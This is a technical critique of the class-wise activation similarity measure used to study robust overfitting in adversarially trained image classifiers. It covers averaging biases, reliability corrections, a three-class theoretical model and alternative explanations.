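CAS compares the average feature attributions for automobiles with those for trucks. Wei and colleagues tried instead comparing every automobile picture with every truck picture and averaging the cosines, but the entries of the matrix stayed near zero throughout adversarial training. They attribute this to the high variance among pictures and regard the result as uninformative.

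Suppose, for example, that two classes have identical true mean attribution vectors. Each picture's vector is this mean plus its own variation, which is unrelated between pictures and has 99 times the squared length of the mean. If the mean has squared length 1, each picture's vector has a squared length of about 100. Two pictures share only the mean, so the expected dot product of their vectors is 1 and their cosine is about 0.01, even though the cosine between the two class means is 1.

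There is an exact relation between the two ways of averaging. Scale every picture's vector to length 1, and write $u_i$ for the average of the scaled vectors of class $i$. The average cosine over all pairs of pictures from classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{N_i N_j}\sum_{x,\,x'} \cos\big(A_i(x), A_j(x')\big) = u_i \cdot u_j$$

Dividing the right-hand side by the lengths of $u_i$ and $u_j$ gives the cosine between the class averages. In the model, both lengths are close to 0.1 when there are many pictures, so an all-pairs average of 0.01 corresponds to a cosine of 1.

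The near-zero matrix may therefore contain the same pattern as the ordinary one, on a much smaller scale. With 1,000 pictures per class and variation spread evenly over 512 units, chance would shift the all-pairs average by only about 0.0002, so a value of 0.01 would be easy to detect. It is unclear whether this holds for Wei and colleagues' networks, but one could check by printing the values with more decimals and comparing them with the average cosine between different pictures of the same class. Scaling the vectors before taking class means also prevents pictures with large activities from dominating, which alone may justify doing it.

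As their other remedy, Wei and colleagues matched each picture of class $i$ with the most similar picture of class $j$, then averaged the cosines of these matches over class $i$. The resulting total, which they call I-CAS, decreased from the most robust checkpoint (a saved state of the network) to the last one, as CAS did.

Taking a maximum biases this version upwards. Even if a picture has no real counterpart in the other class, its cosines scatter around zero, and the search picks the largest. For independent random vectors with 512 entries, the largest of 1,000 cosines is about 0.14 on average, so ten unrelated classes would have an I-CAS of about 13. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the general theory for random directions. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular, but the closest pair becomes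 more similar as the number of vectors grows.

The bias can differ between checkpoints even though the number of pictures is the same, because it also depends on how many units carry the variation. If 50 units carry nearly all of it, the best of 1,000 random cosines rises to about 0.44. A network that comes to depend on fewer units during training could therefore show a higher I-CAS without its classes sharing any more features. One safeguard is to choose the best match using a random half of the units and compute the cosine on the other half. This should remove matches due to chance and keep real resemblances.

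Matching is still useful for some questions. If only pickup trucks resemble automobiles, the mean truck may look different from the mean automobile, but an automobile will have a good match among the pickups. The matrix is then no longer symmetric, because most trucks may have no close match among the automobiles.

### How many pictures the averages need

Averaging reduces the variation but does not remove it. In the model above, the mean of $N$ pictures retains variation with a squared length of $99/N$, so the cosine between the two class means is about

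$$\frac{1}{1 + 99/N} = \frac{N}{N + 99}$$

| Pictures per class | Expected cosine (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |

These sample sizes occur in practice. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, CIFAR-100 has 100, and the validation set of Tiny ImageNet, which Wei and colleagues also used, has 50. So the same degree of sharing could produce a much lower mean cosine on the datasets with more classes, and dividing CAS by the number of pairs does not correct for this.

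Comparing two checkpoints on the same pictures keeps the sample size equal, but the variation between pictures can still change. If it grew from 99 to 400 times the squared length of the mean, the cosine with 1,000 pictures would fall from 0.91 to 0.71, with no change in what the classes share. Wei and colleagues do not report how stable their class averages are at each checkpoint, so a reader cannot tell how much of a fall in CAS comes from greater variation between pictures.

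Split-half reliability measures that stability. Divide the pictures of one class at random into two halves, compute the mean attribution vector of each half, and take the cosine $r$ between them. Since a half contains fewer pictures than the class, the Spearman–Brown formula converts $r$ to the reliability of the full average:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

In the model with 100 pictures, each half has 50, so $r$ is 0.34 and $R$ is 0.50. The correlation from a single split depends on how the pictures happen to be divided. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies the method to human ratings of images, uses 20 random splits. It averages the correlations after a Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, and then applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the result.

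The reliabilities of two classes show how far sampling has reduced the cosine between them. If the variation is independent between pictures and averages to zero at every unit, the expected cosine is approximately

$$C_{\text{observed}}[i,j] = C_{\text{true}}[i,j]\,\sqrt{R_i R_j}$$

This relation also helps in interpreting low values. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text in a prompt changes language models' answers, uses it to check whether noise had hidden a real relationship behind near-zero correlations between models. On one benchmark the square-root factor was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more, and noise alone could not explain the result. An analyst can apply the same reasoning to two classes with a cosine near zero.

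Dividing the observed cosine by $\sqrt{R_i R_j}$ estimates the true cosine. In the model with 100 pictures, 0.50 divided by 0.50 is 1, the correct answer. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a variant that doesn't need the Spearman–Brown formula. It divides the typical correlation between halves from different sources by the typical correlation between halves from the same source. With 50 pictures in each half, both cosines in the model are 0.34, so their ratio is again 1.

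The correction is risky when the reliabilities are low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. Li and Ni (*Measured or Real?*, 2026) correlated two measures of how difficult training pictures are, separately in each class of CIFAR-100. After the standard correction, the correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest value was about 24,000. They prove that using separate training runs for the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve the problem. Their rule corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and it divides by the upper end of each confidence interval, which makes the correction smaller. The rule's guarantees assume normally distributed noise and a particular estimate of reliability, so they do not carry over directly to attribution vectors. The same caution still applies, and for a class with low reliability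 it is better to add pictures than to correct the cosine.

Replacing the cosine with a distance does not avoid the problem. Noise makes distances too large, as *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) explains for brain recordings. Researchers in that field reduce the bias by combining estimates from independent parts of the data, but this does not work the same way for distances based on Pearson correlation.

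Comparing split halves cannot detect two other sources of error. The first is background that appears in every image of a class. If every automobile photograph shows a road, both halves will contain roads, and the average will be stable even if it partly reflects the road. The second is variation between training runs. Both halves come from the same trained network, so they do not show how the matrix would change if one trained the network again. To measure that, one should train the network several times, compute a separate matrix for each run, and average the matrices, not the attribution vectors, because unit 7 in one run need not correspond to unit 7 in another. When Li and Ni compared the penultimate layers of networks trained from different random starts, the reliability of single units was 0.003, and it rose to 0.813 after they rotated the layers into alignment.

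### Matching the choice to the question

The table lists the main options and the question each one suits. Two CAS values can be compared only if both were computed with the same option for each decision.

| Decision | Choice | Question it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Drop negative cosines, as in CAS | Do the evidence for and the evidence against the two classes agree overall? | Opposed units can cancel a shared one |
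| Sign | Drop negative entries first, as in DeepResolve | Do the classes share evidence in their favour? | Loses channels that signal a pattern by becoming less active |
| Layer | Penultimate | Do the final scores draw on the same units? | Misses features shared only in earlier layers |
| Layer | Intermediate | Do the classes share simpler patterns? | Contributions are no longer exact |
| Data | Weights alone | How does the network group the classes, whatever the pictures? | Ignores which units real pictures activate |
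| Data | Gradient ascent on a layer | Which channels would favour a class most? | Real inputs may seldom activate them |
| Averaging | Class means | Do the classes share features on average? | Too few pictures lower the cosine |
| Averaging | All pairs of pictures | How alike are two typical pictures? | Values can be close to zero even when the means agree |
| Averaging | Best match for each picture | Does the other class contain a similar picture? | Taking the maximum inflates the result |

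## What the measure found in adversarially trained classifiers

Wei and colleagues devised CAS to study robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered test pictures peaks and then falls during adversarial training, while accuracy on altered training pictures keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described this as a general problem of such training. In their experiments, the test error dipped briefly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the steps used to update the weights) and then climbed. Stopping training near the peak avoids the drop in test accuracy but doesn't explain why it happens.

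Wei and colleagues think the network gets worse because it stops using features that several classes share. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they also fit explanations that don't involve shared features.

### How CAS changed during training

The main network was a PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Wei and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The table gives CAS and robust accuracy for this network and for two others trained against stronger attacks.

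| Checkpoint | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At each bound, CAS rises until the best checkpoint and then falls by more than half. At 8/255, for example, the mean positive cosine rises from 0.19 to 0.28 and then falls to 0.10.

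CAS also falls further when robust overfitting is more severe. With a bound of 2/255, overfitting is mild and the best and last matrices barely differ. Overfitting and the difference between the matrices both grow as the bound approaches 8/255, then shrink beyond it. For the three bounds in the table, from smallest to largest, CAS falls by 16.6, 10.2 and 9.1 after its peak, and accuracy falls by 5.3, 4.6 and 3.2 percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that a very strong attack stops the network from learning many shared features, so fewer can be lost later.

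CAS falls from its peak by different amounts for the three training bounds because the peaks differ. Its value at the last checkpoint is almost the same for all three. The peaks are hard to compare because the attack on the test images may have grown with the training bound, as the accuracies suggest, and a stronger attack could have lowered CAS by itself.

Wei and colleagues found the same fall between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. They also found it when they limited the overall size of the alteration (an $\ell_2$ bound of 128/255) instead of the change to each pixel value, and when they used their sample-by-sample version of the measure. The fall is therefore not specific to one architecture or dataset, but these checks all use the same kind of comparison, so they share its weaknesses.

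Two further experiments are harder to interpret. One used fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a single attack step. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a network trained this way can suddenly lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. After such a collapse, Wei and colleagues measured a CAS of 2.1, close to the 1.6 that independent random vectors would give. They conclude that the network had lost nearly all its shared features. But once the attack succeeds on almost every picture, the altered automobiles mostly activate units that belong to other classes. The automobile row of the head gives those units little or negative weight, so CAS would probably be low whatever caused the collapse.

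The other experiment used ordinary training, without an attack. CAS hardly changed between epochs 150 and 200, when ordinary training shows little overfitting, and it was much lower than in adversarially trained networks. Wei and colleagues say CAS is usually above 20 for adversarial training, which fits the best checkpoint but not the last one, where it was 9.0. Part of the gap between ordinary and robust networks may come from the pictures, since Wei and colleagues altered the pictures only for the robust networks. Measuring CAS for the robust networks on unaltered pictures would show how much.

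### Why training might discard useful features

The proposed cause is the standard one-hot training label, which assigns probability 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. If a photograph shows an automobile, training with this label penalises the classifier for any probability it gives to "truck" because of the wheels.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_{\text{auto}}$ for this photograph. Suppose a wheel unit has the same positive weight $w$ for automobile and truck and no weight for other classes. A small increase in its activity $h$ changes the loss at the rate

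$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = -w\,(1 - p_{\text{auto}} - p_{\text{truck}})$$

The wheel unit's benefit is thus proportional to the total probability of the eight classes other than automobile and truck. For a roof unit with weight $w$ for automobile only, the benefit is $w(1 - p_{\text{auto}})$. At the start of training, when all ten classes have a probability of 0.1, the wheel unit's benefit is $0.8w$ and the roof unit's is $0.9w$. Later the network might assign 0.90 to automobile, 0.08 to truck and 0.02 to the other eight classes combined. The wheel unit's benefit is then $0.02w$ and the roof unit's is $0.10w$, so training favours the roof unit by five to one.

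Wei and colleagues describe the shared feature as adding to the loss by raising the truck logit. With equal weights, the feature never adds to the loss, but its benefit disappears sooner. They used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and could then shrink the wheel weights toward zero.

The wheels still matter on new pictures, where an attacker can obscure the roof and push the network's prediction from automobile towards any other class. The hypothesis therefore explains how further training can reduce the loss on training pictures while making the network less robust on new ones.

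Wei and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps of altered pictures that the best checkpoint classified correctly and the last one did not. For one automobile, the best checkpoint's map covers most of the car, including a wheel, while the last checkpoint's map covers only the curved roof. For a deer, the last checkpoint's map concentrates on the antlers. They acknowledge that many pictures show no such clear pattern. Also, because they chose pictures that the last checkpoint got wrong, its maps can be expected to show less support for the correct class, whatever the reason for the mistakes.

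### A three-class model of the trade-off

Wei and colleagues support the hypothesis with a small mathematical model. It has three classes and six features. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two classes. A feature that belongs to the class of the sample has a normally distributed value with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the remaining features are 0. The classifier gives every class-specific feature the weight $w_1$ and every shared feature the weight $w_2$, neither of them negative:

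$$z_i = w_1\,(\text{own feature}) + w_2\,(\text{sum of the two shared features})$$

The attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$, which must be less than $\mu/2$. The loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ on large weights. Under the worst attack, its average is

$$L = -(\mu - 2\epsilon)\,w_1 - \Big(\mu - 2\epsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)w_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

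The term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ is the extra cost of sharing. Each rival class has one feature in common with the true class, and the stronger rival is the one whose shared feature happens to be larger. On average, the larger of two such values exceeds the mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Minimising the loss gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

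From this model, Wei and colleagues derive three theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** Training always keeps the class-specific features, but it drops the shared ones once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$.
- **Theorem 2.** For $w_2$ between 0 and $w_1$, a larger $w_2$ makes it more likely that the true class outscores a given rival under attack.
- **Theorem 3.** Label smoothing, which moves a fraction $\beta$ of the loss into a reward for the other classes' logits, raises the bound at which training drops the shared features.

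They also prove that smoothing gives the shared features more weight at every bound below the new threshold.

The model makes a prediction for the attribution matrix. The mean vectors of two classes have only one contributing entry in common, the feature that both use, so their cosine is

$$\cos = \frac{w_2^2}{w_1^2 + 2w_2^2}$$

It equals 1/3 when the weights are equal. The attack doesn't change it, because the attack lowers every contributing feature by the same amount. The table gives the values for an invented case with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and, in the last column, $\beta = 0.1$.

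| Bound $\epsilon$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Cosine | Cosine with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Without smoothing, the cosine reaches 0 at a bound of about 0.36.

The published proofs contain some errors. In the proof of Theorem 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ should be positive above the threshold, not negative. In the smoothed loss, the coefficient of $w_1$ should be $-(1-\beta)\mu + (2-3\beta)\epsilon$, but the minus sign on the first term is missing. As printed, the formula would set $w_1$ to zero. Theorem 3 also needs the condition $\mu\beta/(1-\beta) < \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Otherwise the new threshold lies outside the permitted range and training keeps the shared features at every bound. In the example, this happens when $\beta$ exceeds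 0.22. These corrections don't affect the main conclusions of Theorems 1 and 3.

Theorem 2 has a more serious limitation, because its proof considers one rival at a time. To classify a sample correctly, the network has to beat both rivals at once. For the invented case, the two probabilities are as follows:

| Bound | Weight on shared features | Beats one given rival | Beats both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
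| 0.3 | none | 79% | 79% |
| 0.3 | as trained | 84% | 80% |
| 0.3 | equal to $w_1$ | 87% | 79% |
| 0.4 | none (as trained) | 66% | 66% |
| 0.4 | equal to $w_1$ | 71% | 57% |

At a bound of 0.4, training drops the shared features. Restoring them at full weight would reduce robust accuracy from 66 to 57 per cent, because the margin over the stronger rival depends on the smaller of two attacked shared features. The smaller one averages $\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, which also determines whether training keeps $w_2$ above zero. A small weight on shared features therefore improves accuracy only at the bounds where training keeps them, so the model gives no evidence that training discards features that would have helped.

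It doesn't reproduce the course of training either. The loss is linear in the weights apart from the penalty, so the reward for a shared feature stays constant throughout training. The hypothesis depends on that reward shrinking as the loss falls. If gradient descent starts from zero at a bound below the threshold, $w_1$ and $w_2$ grow in fixed proportion and the cosine never changes. From other starting weights, the cosine can rise or fall, but it cannot rise and then fall as CAS did. The loss is also an average over the whole distribution, so there is no separate training set to overfit.

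The model predicts the most sharing when there is no attack, but ordinary networks had a lower CAS than robust ones. Wei and colleagues leave out the fragile patterns that ordinary networks exploit, so this finding does not directly contradict the model, but the model cannot explain the difference between ordinary and adversarial training.

### Is the fall in CAS a cause?

CAS and robust accuracy do not rise and fall together throughout training. At all three bounds in the first table, CAS is higher at epoch 10 than at the last checkpoint, but robust accuracy is lower. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a network at epoch 10 has not yet learned many class-specific features. However, it means that a high CAS does not generally indicate a robust network, and that the evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from the decline after the peak.

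That decline follows a deliberate cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. Of the matrices that Wei and colleagues print for every stage of training, the one for epoch 110 shows the most similarity. A smaller learning rate lets the network fit individual training images more closely. This could reduce both CAS and test accuracy without either affecting the other.

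It is also unclear whether the network forgot anything. Cosine similarity depends on how large the shared contributions are relative to the rest. In the earlier worked example, the automobile and truck vectors, (2, 0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 0, 0), have a cosine of 0.31. If the contributions of the roof and the cargo box double, the cosine falls to 0.10, even though wheels still add 2 to each logit. CAS can therefore fall because other contributions have grown. Reporting the contributions at both checkpoints, before dividing by the vector lengths, would distinguish this from a loss of shared features.

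The direct test would be to remove the shared units from the best network and see whether robust accuracy falls, but Wei and colleagues don't report doing this. No independent group appears to have published a replication, although the paper came out in July 2025.

### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Researchers have not agreed on a cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists proposals based on the stability of training, its dynamics, and the complexity of the function the network has to represent. Some competing explanations rest on experiments that changed the training procedure, and such experiments are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between checkpoints.

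Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute robust overfitting to lowering the learning rate. (Yisen Wang co-wrote both this paper and the one on CAS.) Overfitting followed whenever they cut the rate and did not occur when they kept it constant. Rice and colleagues had found that smoother schedules still led to overfitting, but those schedules also lower the rate.

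Wang and colleagues explain this by fragile patterns, which help to predict a label but can be changed by a small attack. Suppose an attack adds faint ship patterns to a training picture of an automobile. At the lower learning rate, the network can memorise that these patterns mean "automobile". Real ships contain similar patterns, so at test time an attacker can more easily make the network classify a ship as an automobile. As evidence, they collected altered training pictures that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and retested them on later checkpoints. The network got most of them right after the learning rate was cut, but fewer than 25 per cent without a cut.

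Their explanation also predicts that mistakes in the reverse direction should increase after the cut. If attacks made the classifier label training automobiles as ships before the cut, it should label test ships as automobiles more often afterward. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of mistake grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. The shared-feature hypothesis doesn't obviously explain this reversal. It does predict more confusion between shared-feature classes and the rest, which one could check in the same confusion matrices.

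Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, intervened on the training pictures instead. At epoch 100, they selected those whose loss under attack was below 1.7. Removing these pictures greatly reduced robust overfitting, but keeping them without the adversarial alterations did not. They concluded that the pictures themselves trigger robust overfitting, and they propose that the alterations then make the learned features generalise less well. They also imitated robust overfitting by adding a second, gradually growing alteration to the training pictures between epochs 50 and 100.

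The removal experiment is compatible with the shared-feature hypothesis. When the loss on a picture is low, little probability remains on third classes, so shared features barely help. Removing such pictures would leave those on which shared features still help. Measuring CAS in both versions of the experiment would help test the hypothesis. If shared features are the cause, CAS should stay high when the low-loss pictures are removed and fall when only their alterations are removed.

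Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to pictures that a network of a given size cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds, and recorded the training pictures that all 60 misclassified at their peak. There were 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. When they replaced up to a fifth of an easily learned training set with such pictures, robust overfitting became worse as the fraction grew. They argue that a network can fit these pictures only by memorising noise, which an attacker can then exploit.

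They prove a version of this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of the two useful features in the data. The network learns and keeps the other feature, but memorised noise outweighs it under attack. CAS might then fall even though the network has lost no shared feature, because memorised noise responds irregularly to new pictures and makes the class averages less stable.

The theory and simulations of Lee and Chung involve only two classes. Wei and colleagues point out that a feature common to both classes cannot influence a two-class decision, which is why their model has three. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) also proves, for two classes and structured data, that a small convolutional network memorises its training set robustly but remains vulnerable on new data. At least in these simplified settings, robust overfitting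 occurs without any loss of shared features. This could be tested on real pictures by adversarially training one network on just automobiles and cats and another on all ten classes. If the two-class network overfits as badly as the other, the loss of shared features cannot be the main cause.

Other results suggest that a low robust training loss is not harmful in itself. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which a two-layer transformer reaches almost zero loss on altered training data and still has a small error on altered test data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the usual attacker, which maximises the same loss that the network minimises, with one that has a separate objective based on the margin between logits. This change eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments. If the network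 still learns from one-hot labels in that set-up, the pressure against shared features remains, so CAS should fall even though accuracy does not, which would count against the hypothesis.

### Why soft labels help

In knowledge distillation, a second network, the teacher, supplies target probabilities for each picture. If the teacher assigns 5 per cent to "truck" on a photograph of an automobile, the network being trained no longer has to push that probability to zero, and a wheel unit can contribute to both logits with a smaller increase in the loss. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which such soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41 to 48 per cent. In their own experiment with distillation, the matrices for the best and last checkpoints looked much alike, and CAS differed little. This fits their hypothesis, but any method that prevents robust overfitting could keep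 the two checkpoints similar.

Lee and Chung show that the benefit depends on the teacher. They compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. On the images that the student could not learn, one teacher's predictions were almost certain, with an average entropy of 0.059, while the other's were much less certain, with an average entropy of 1.882. (Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one class and 2.30 when it is spread evenly over ten.) Students of the confident teacher lost 7.23 percentage points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, compared with 0.53 for students of the uncertain teacher.

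They see this as evidence that uncertainty stops the student from memorising noise. *Soften to Defend* (2024) offers a related explanation, in which softer labels limit how much the model memorises labels that are wrong or too confident for the altered pictures. But the comparison of teachers also fits the shared-feature hypothesis, since a very confident teacher gives nearly one-hot labels.

One could tell the explanations apart by shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the incorrect classes. An automobile might then get 5 per cent for "frog" and almost nothing for "truck". The labels would be exactly as uncertain as before, but they would no longer reflect which classes share features. If the labels help only because they are uncertain, the student should still avoid robust overfitting. If they help by preserving shared features, most of the benefit should disappear.

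Soft labels could also raise CAS simply by changing the sizes of the weights in the head. With less pressure to separate automobiles from trucks, the weights on the roof and the cargo box can be smaller. Halving those two contributions in the worked example raises the cosine from 0.31 to 0.64, even though the wheels contribute as much as before.

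## When a high correlation does not mean shared features

Changing the size of a few weights in the head can double a cosine, and some changes to the weights alter it while every predicted probability stays the same. Wei and colleagues nevertheless go from similar attribution vectors to shared features in one step, for which they cite earlier work. The step relies on five assumptions:

- A weight of zero means that the unit has no effect on the class.
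- The units are the right axes for the comparison.
- Each unit stands for one pattern.
- The geometry of the last layer reflects the patterns in the pictures.
- A shared pattern is part of the objects and not of their surroundings.

### Adding the same weights to every class

Adding the same vector to every row of the head changes the attribution vectors but not the probabilities, because softmax cancels any shift common to all the logits. In the worked example with automobile, truck and cat, the cosine between automobile and truck is 0.31. Subtracting the mean row from every row lowers it to 0.14. Adding 3 to every class's wheel weight raises it to 0.88, and subtracting 1 from every class's wheel weight brings it to 0.

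In practice, the training procedure usually settles the matter. For one picture, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the row of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,h$$

where $y_c$ is the probability that the label assigns to the class. The probabilities $p_c$ sum to one over the classes, and so do the $y_c$, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. Gradient descent therefore never moves the mean row, and weight decay shrinks it a little at each step. This holds for soft labels too.

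Wei and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128 images. If they applied the weight decay to the head, each step removed about 0.05% of the mean row. At about 390 steps per epoch, the mean row would have shrunk to 14% of its starting value after ten epochs and to less than a hundred-millionth after a hundred. The shift therefore probably did not affect their best and last checkpoints.

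This argument fails if the head has no weight decay. It also fails with Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, because Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so the updates to the different rows no longer cancel.

When a network's history is unknown, it is easier to subtract the mean row before computing anything, as Shrikumar and colleagues do. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) does something similar for saliency maps. At each location in the image, it subtracts the average score over all classes and keeps only the positive remainder, which suppresses evidence that supports many classes about equally.

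Centring makes the cosine depend on the list of classes. With only two classes, the centred rows are exact opposites, so if activities are never negative, the cosine cannot exceed zero and CAS is zero for every such network. Zero is correct here, because shared features cannot influence a two-way decision. But the dependence on the class list means that we cannot infer from a centred CAS on ten classes how the network would score on a subset of them. Centring is also unsuitable for networks without a softmax, such as the DNA networks of Liu and colleagues.

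### Rotating the axes

Another change that leaves all predictions alone is to rotate the activities and the rows of weights together. For any rotation $R$,

$$(R w_c)\cdot(R h) = w_c \cdot h$$

so every logit stays the same, but the products at the individual units do not. Suppose that a layer has two units. Class A has mean activity (1, 0) and weights (1, 0), and class B has mean activity (0, 1) and weights (0, 1). Their attribution vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, class A has activity and weights of (0.71, 0.71), and class B has activity and weights of (−0.71, 0.71). Both attribution vectors are now (0.5, 0.5), and their cosine is 1.

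A better-known problem is that cosines can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that recommend items to users. Such a model gives each user and each item a vector (an embedding) and uses their dot product to predict whether the user will choose the item. If training penalises only the size of these products, any coordinate can be stretched in the item vectors and shrunk by the same factor in the user vectors without affecting the predictions. This rescaling does change the cosines between items. In one case in the paper, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

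Rescaling does not affect the cosines of attribution vectors, but rotation does. For the cosines of activities, it is the other way round:

| Change that leaves the probabilities alone | Cosine of mean activities | Cosine of attribution vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | same | same |
| Halving a unit's activity and doubling its weights | changes | same |
| Rotating activities and weights together | same | changes |
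| Adding one vector to every row of weights | same | changes |

The remedies for rescaling therefore help little here. Steck and colleagues show that penalising the user and item vectors separately, as weight decay does, makes the cosines unique but still permits rotations. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that cosines are sound if training holds every vector at length 1, and that normalising the vectors afterwards is too late. That constraint does not fix the axes either, because rotation preserves length. Bouhsine also argues more generally that a similarity measure should not change under transformations that leave the training objective unchanged, and this principle does apply here.

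Whether this matters depends on how arbitrary the axes are in a real network. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted an invertible linear map after the penultimate layer of a small CIFAR-10 network and built its inverse into the head. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between the activities of different pictures changed by 0.05 on average. Cain's reported overlap implies that about eight of each picture's ten nearest neighbours remained. This confirms the algebra, but it does not show that training leaves the axes arbitrary, because Cain inserted the map by hand.

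The best reply to the rotation argument is that the activation function fixes the axes. ReLU, the most common activation function, sets negative values to zero at each unit separately. In the example above, the rotation gives class B a negative activity, which a ReLU unit cannot produce. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) derives which linear changes before an activation function can be matched by a linear change after it. For ReLU, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), these are only reorderings of the units and multiplications by positive numbers, and neither affects the attribution cosine. The reply holds if a ReLU comes directly before the head, with at most an average over positions in between. A residual network can also end in a plain sum, so this is worth checking in the code.

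The case of transformers is less clear. The units inside their blocks usually use the GELU activation function, for which *Relative Representations* (2024) reports the same kind of restriction. But the head reads from the residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its output, and no activation function acts on that sum. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separately trained language models of the same design and concluded that the axes of their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, a tool trained to reconstruct one model's activities failed on another's, but after a single rotation it recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in those activities. The paper also reports that the rotation is as far from the identity as a random one should be. Reordering the axes would give almost the same distance, so the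 distance alone does not show that the axes are mixed.

Training with Adam may make some axes special even where the architecture does not. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) applied random rotations to the parameters during training and found that Adam performed worse, clearly in transformers but only slightly in ResNets. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect on a small matrix problem. Rotating the starting point changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, whereas gradient descent gave the same solution up to rounding error. These results show that Adam depends on the axes, but they don't show that it aligns them with features. The vision transformer that Wei and colleagues tested is therefore weaker evidence than their convolutional networks. Its two checkpoints come from one training run, so their axes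 are probably comparable, but the level of the cosines is hard to interpret.

An analyst can test whether the matrix depends on the choice of axes by using random ones. This requires only the saved class means and the head. The analyst applies the same random rotation to both, recomputes the matrix, and repeats this a few dozen times. In a wide layer, random axes split each class's logit into many small contributions. If the weights resemble the activities, most of these contributions are positive, which is enough to make classes look alike. If each class's weights point in the same direction as its mean activity and different classes are at right angles, the expected cosine is about 1/3. For ten unrelated classes, that gives a CAS of 30, more than the 25.6 of Wei and colleagues' main network at its best. If a network's own matrix looks like the rotated ones, the analyst learns no more about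 sharing from its units than from random axes.

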